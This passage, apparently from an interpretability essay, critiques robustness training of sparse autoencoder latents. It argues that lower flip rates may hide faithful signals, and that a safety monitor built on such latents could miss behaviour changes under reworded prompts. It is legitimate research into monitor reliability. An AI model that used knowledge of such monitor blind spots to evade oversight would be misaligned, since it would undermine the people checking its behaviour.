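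The penalty depends only on the pre-activations, not on how the model's later layers respond, so it discourages faithful flips as much as artifacts. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a legal topic and the second a stock legal phrase. A paraphrase that removes the phrase moves the activation from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and a latent with encoder row (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0. If a later unit takes only the second coordinate as input, that input also falls from 1 to 0, so the flip is faithful.

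Training for robustness could change the row to (0.9, 0.1). The latent's pre-activation would then fall only from 1 to 0.9, and the latent would stay on while the later unit switched off. If the topic and the phrase nearly always occur together in ordinary text, the old and new latents would be hard to tell apart on that text, and reconstruction error might barely rise. The new latent may be better for finding legal texts, but it would no longer show that the model relies on a phrase. A safety monitor built on it could miss a change in the model's behavior when someone rewords a prompt.

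In one of Huang and colleagues' own checks, the share of active latents that stayed on for the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5% after the extra training. Judging from the gap they report between correct and mismatched paraphrases, the share that stayed on for a mismatched one must also have risen, from about 45% to 51%. Most of the gain therefore also appears when the second text has a different meaning, which suggests that the latents mainly became harder to switch off, and not much better at following meaning. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that dropped out before the extra training had represented concepts that were then lost.

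Other ways to steady the latents have the same problem. Chaudhry and colleagues limit how fast the best sparse code can change when the activation moves, but the limit applies equally to movements that the later layers amplify and to those they ignore. Lowering k also steadies the latents. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, rare latents stayed active on 49.7% of paraphrases with k = 128 and 64.5% with k = 32. But the SAEs with the smaller k reconstructed the activation less accurately, so they left out more of what the model might be using.

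A lower flip rate can't show whether robust training worked as intended. Suppose an ordinary SAE produces 100 flips, of which 60 are artifacts and 40 are faithful. A better SAE might remove all 60 artifacts and leave the 40 faithful flips. An SAE that simply responds less might remove 60% of each kind and also end up with 40 flips, 24 of them artifacts and 16 faithful.

To tell a brittle model from a faulty dictionary, researchers could take each latent flip that disappeared after robust training and add the activation change behind it to the unedited run. If the later layers don't respond, the training probably removed an error in the SAE. If they respond as usual, the model is as brittle as before, and the new SAE no longer shows it. No published study of a robustness-trained SAE appears to have run this test.
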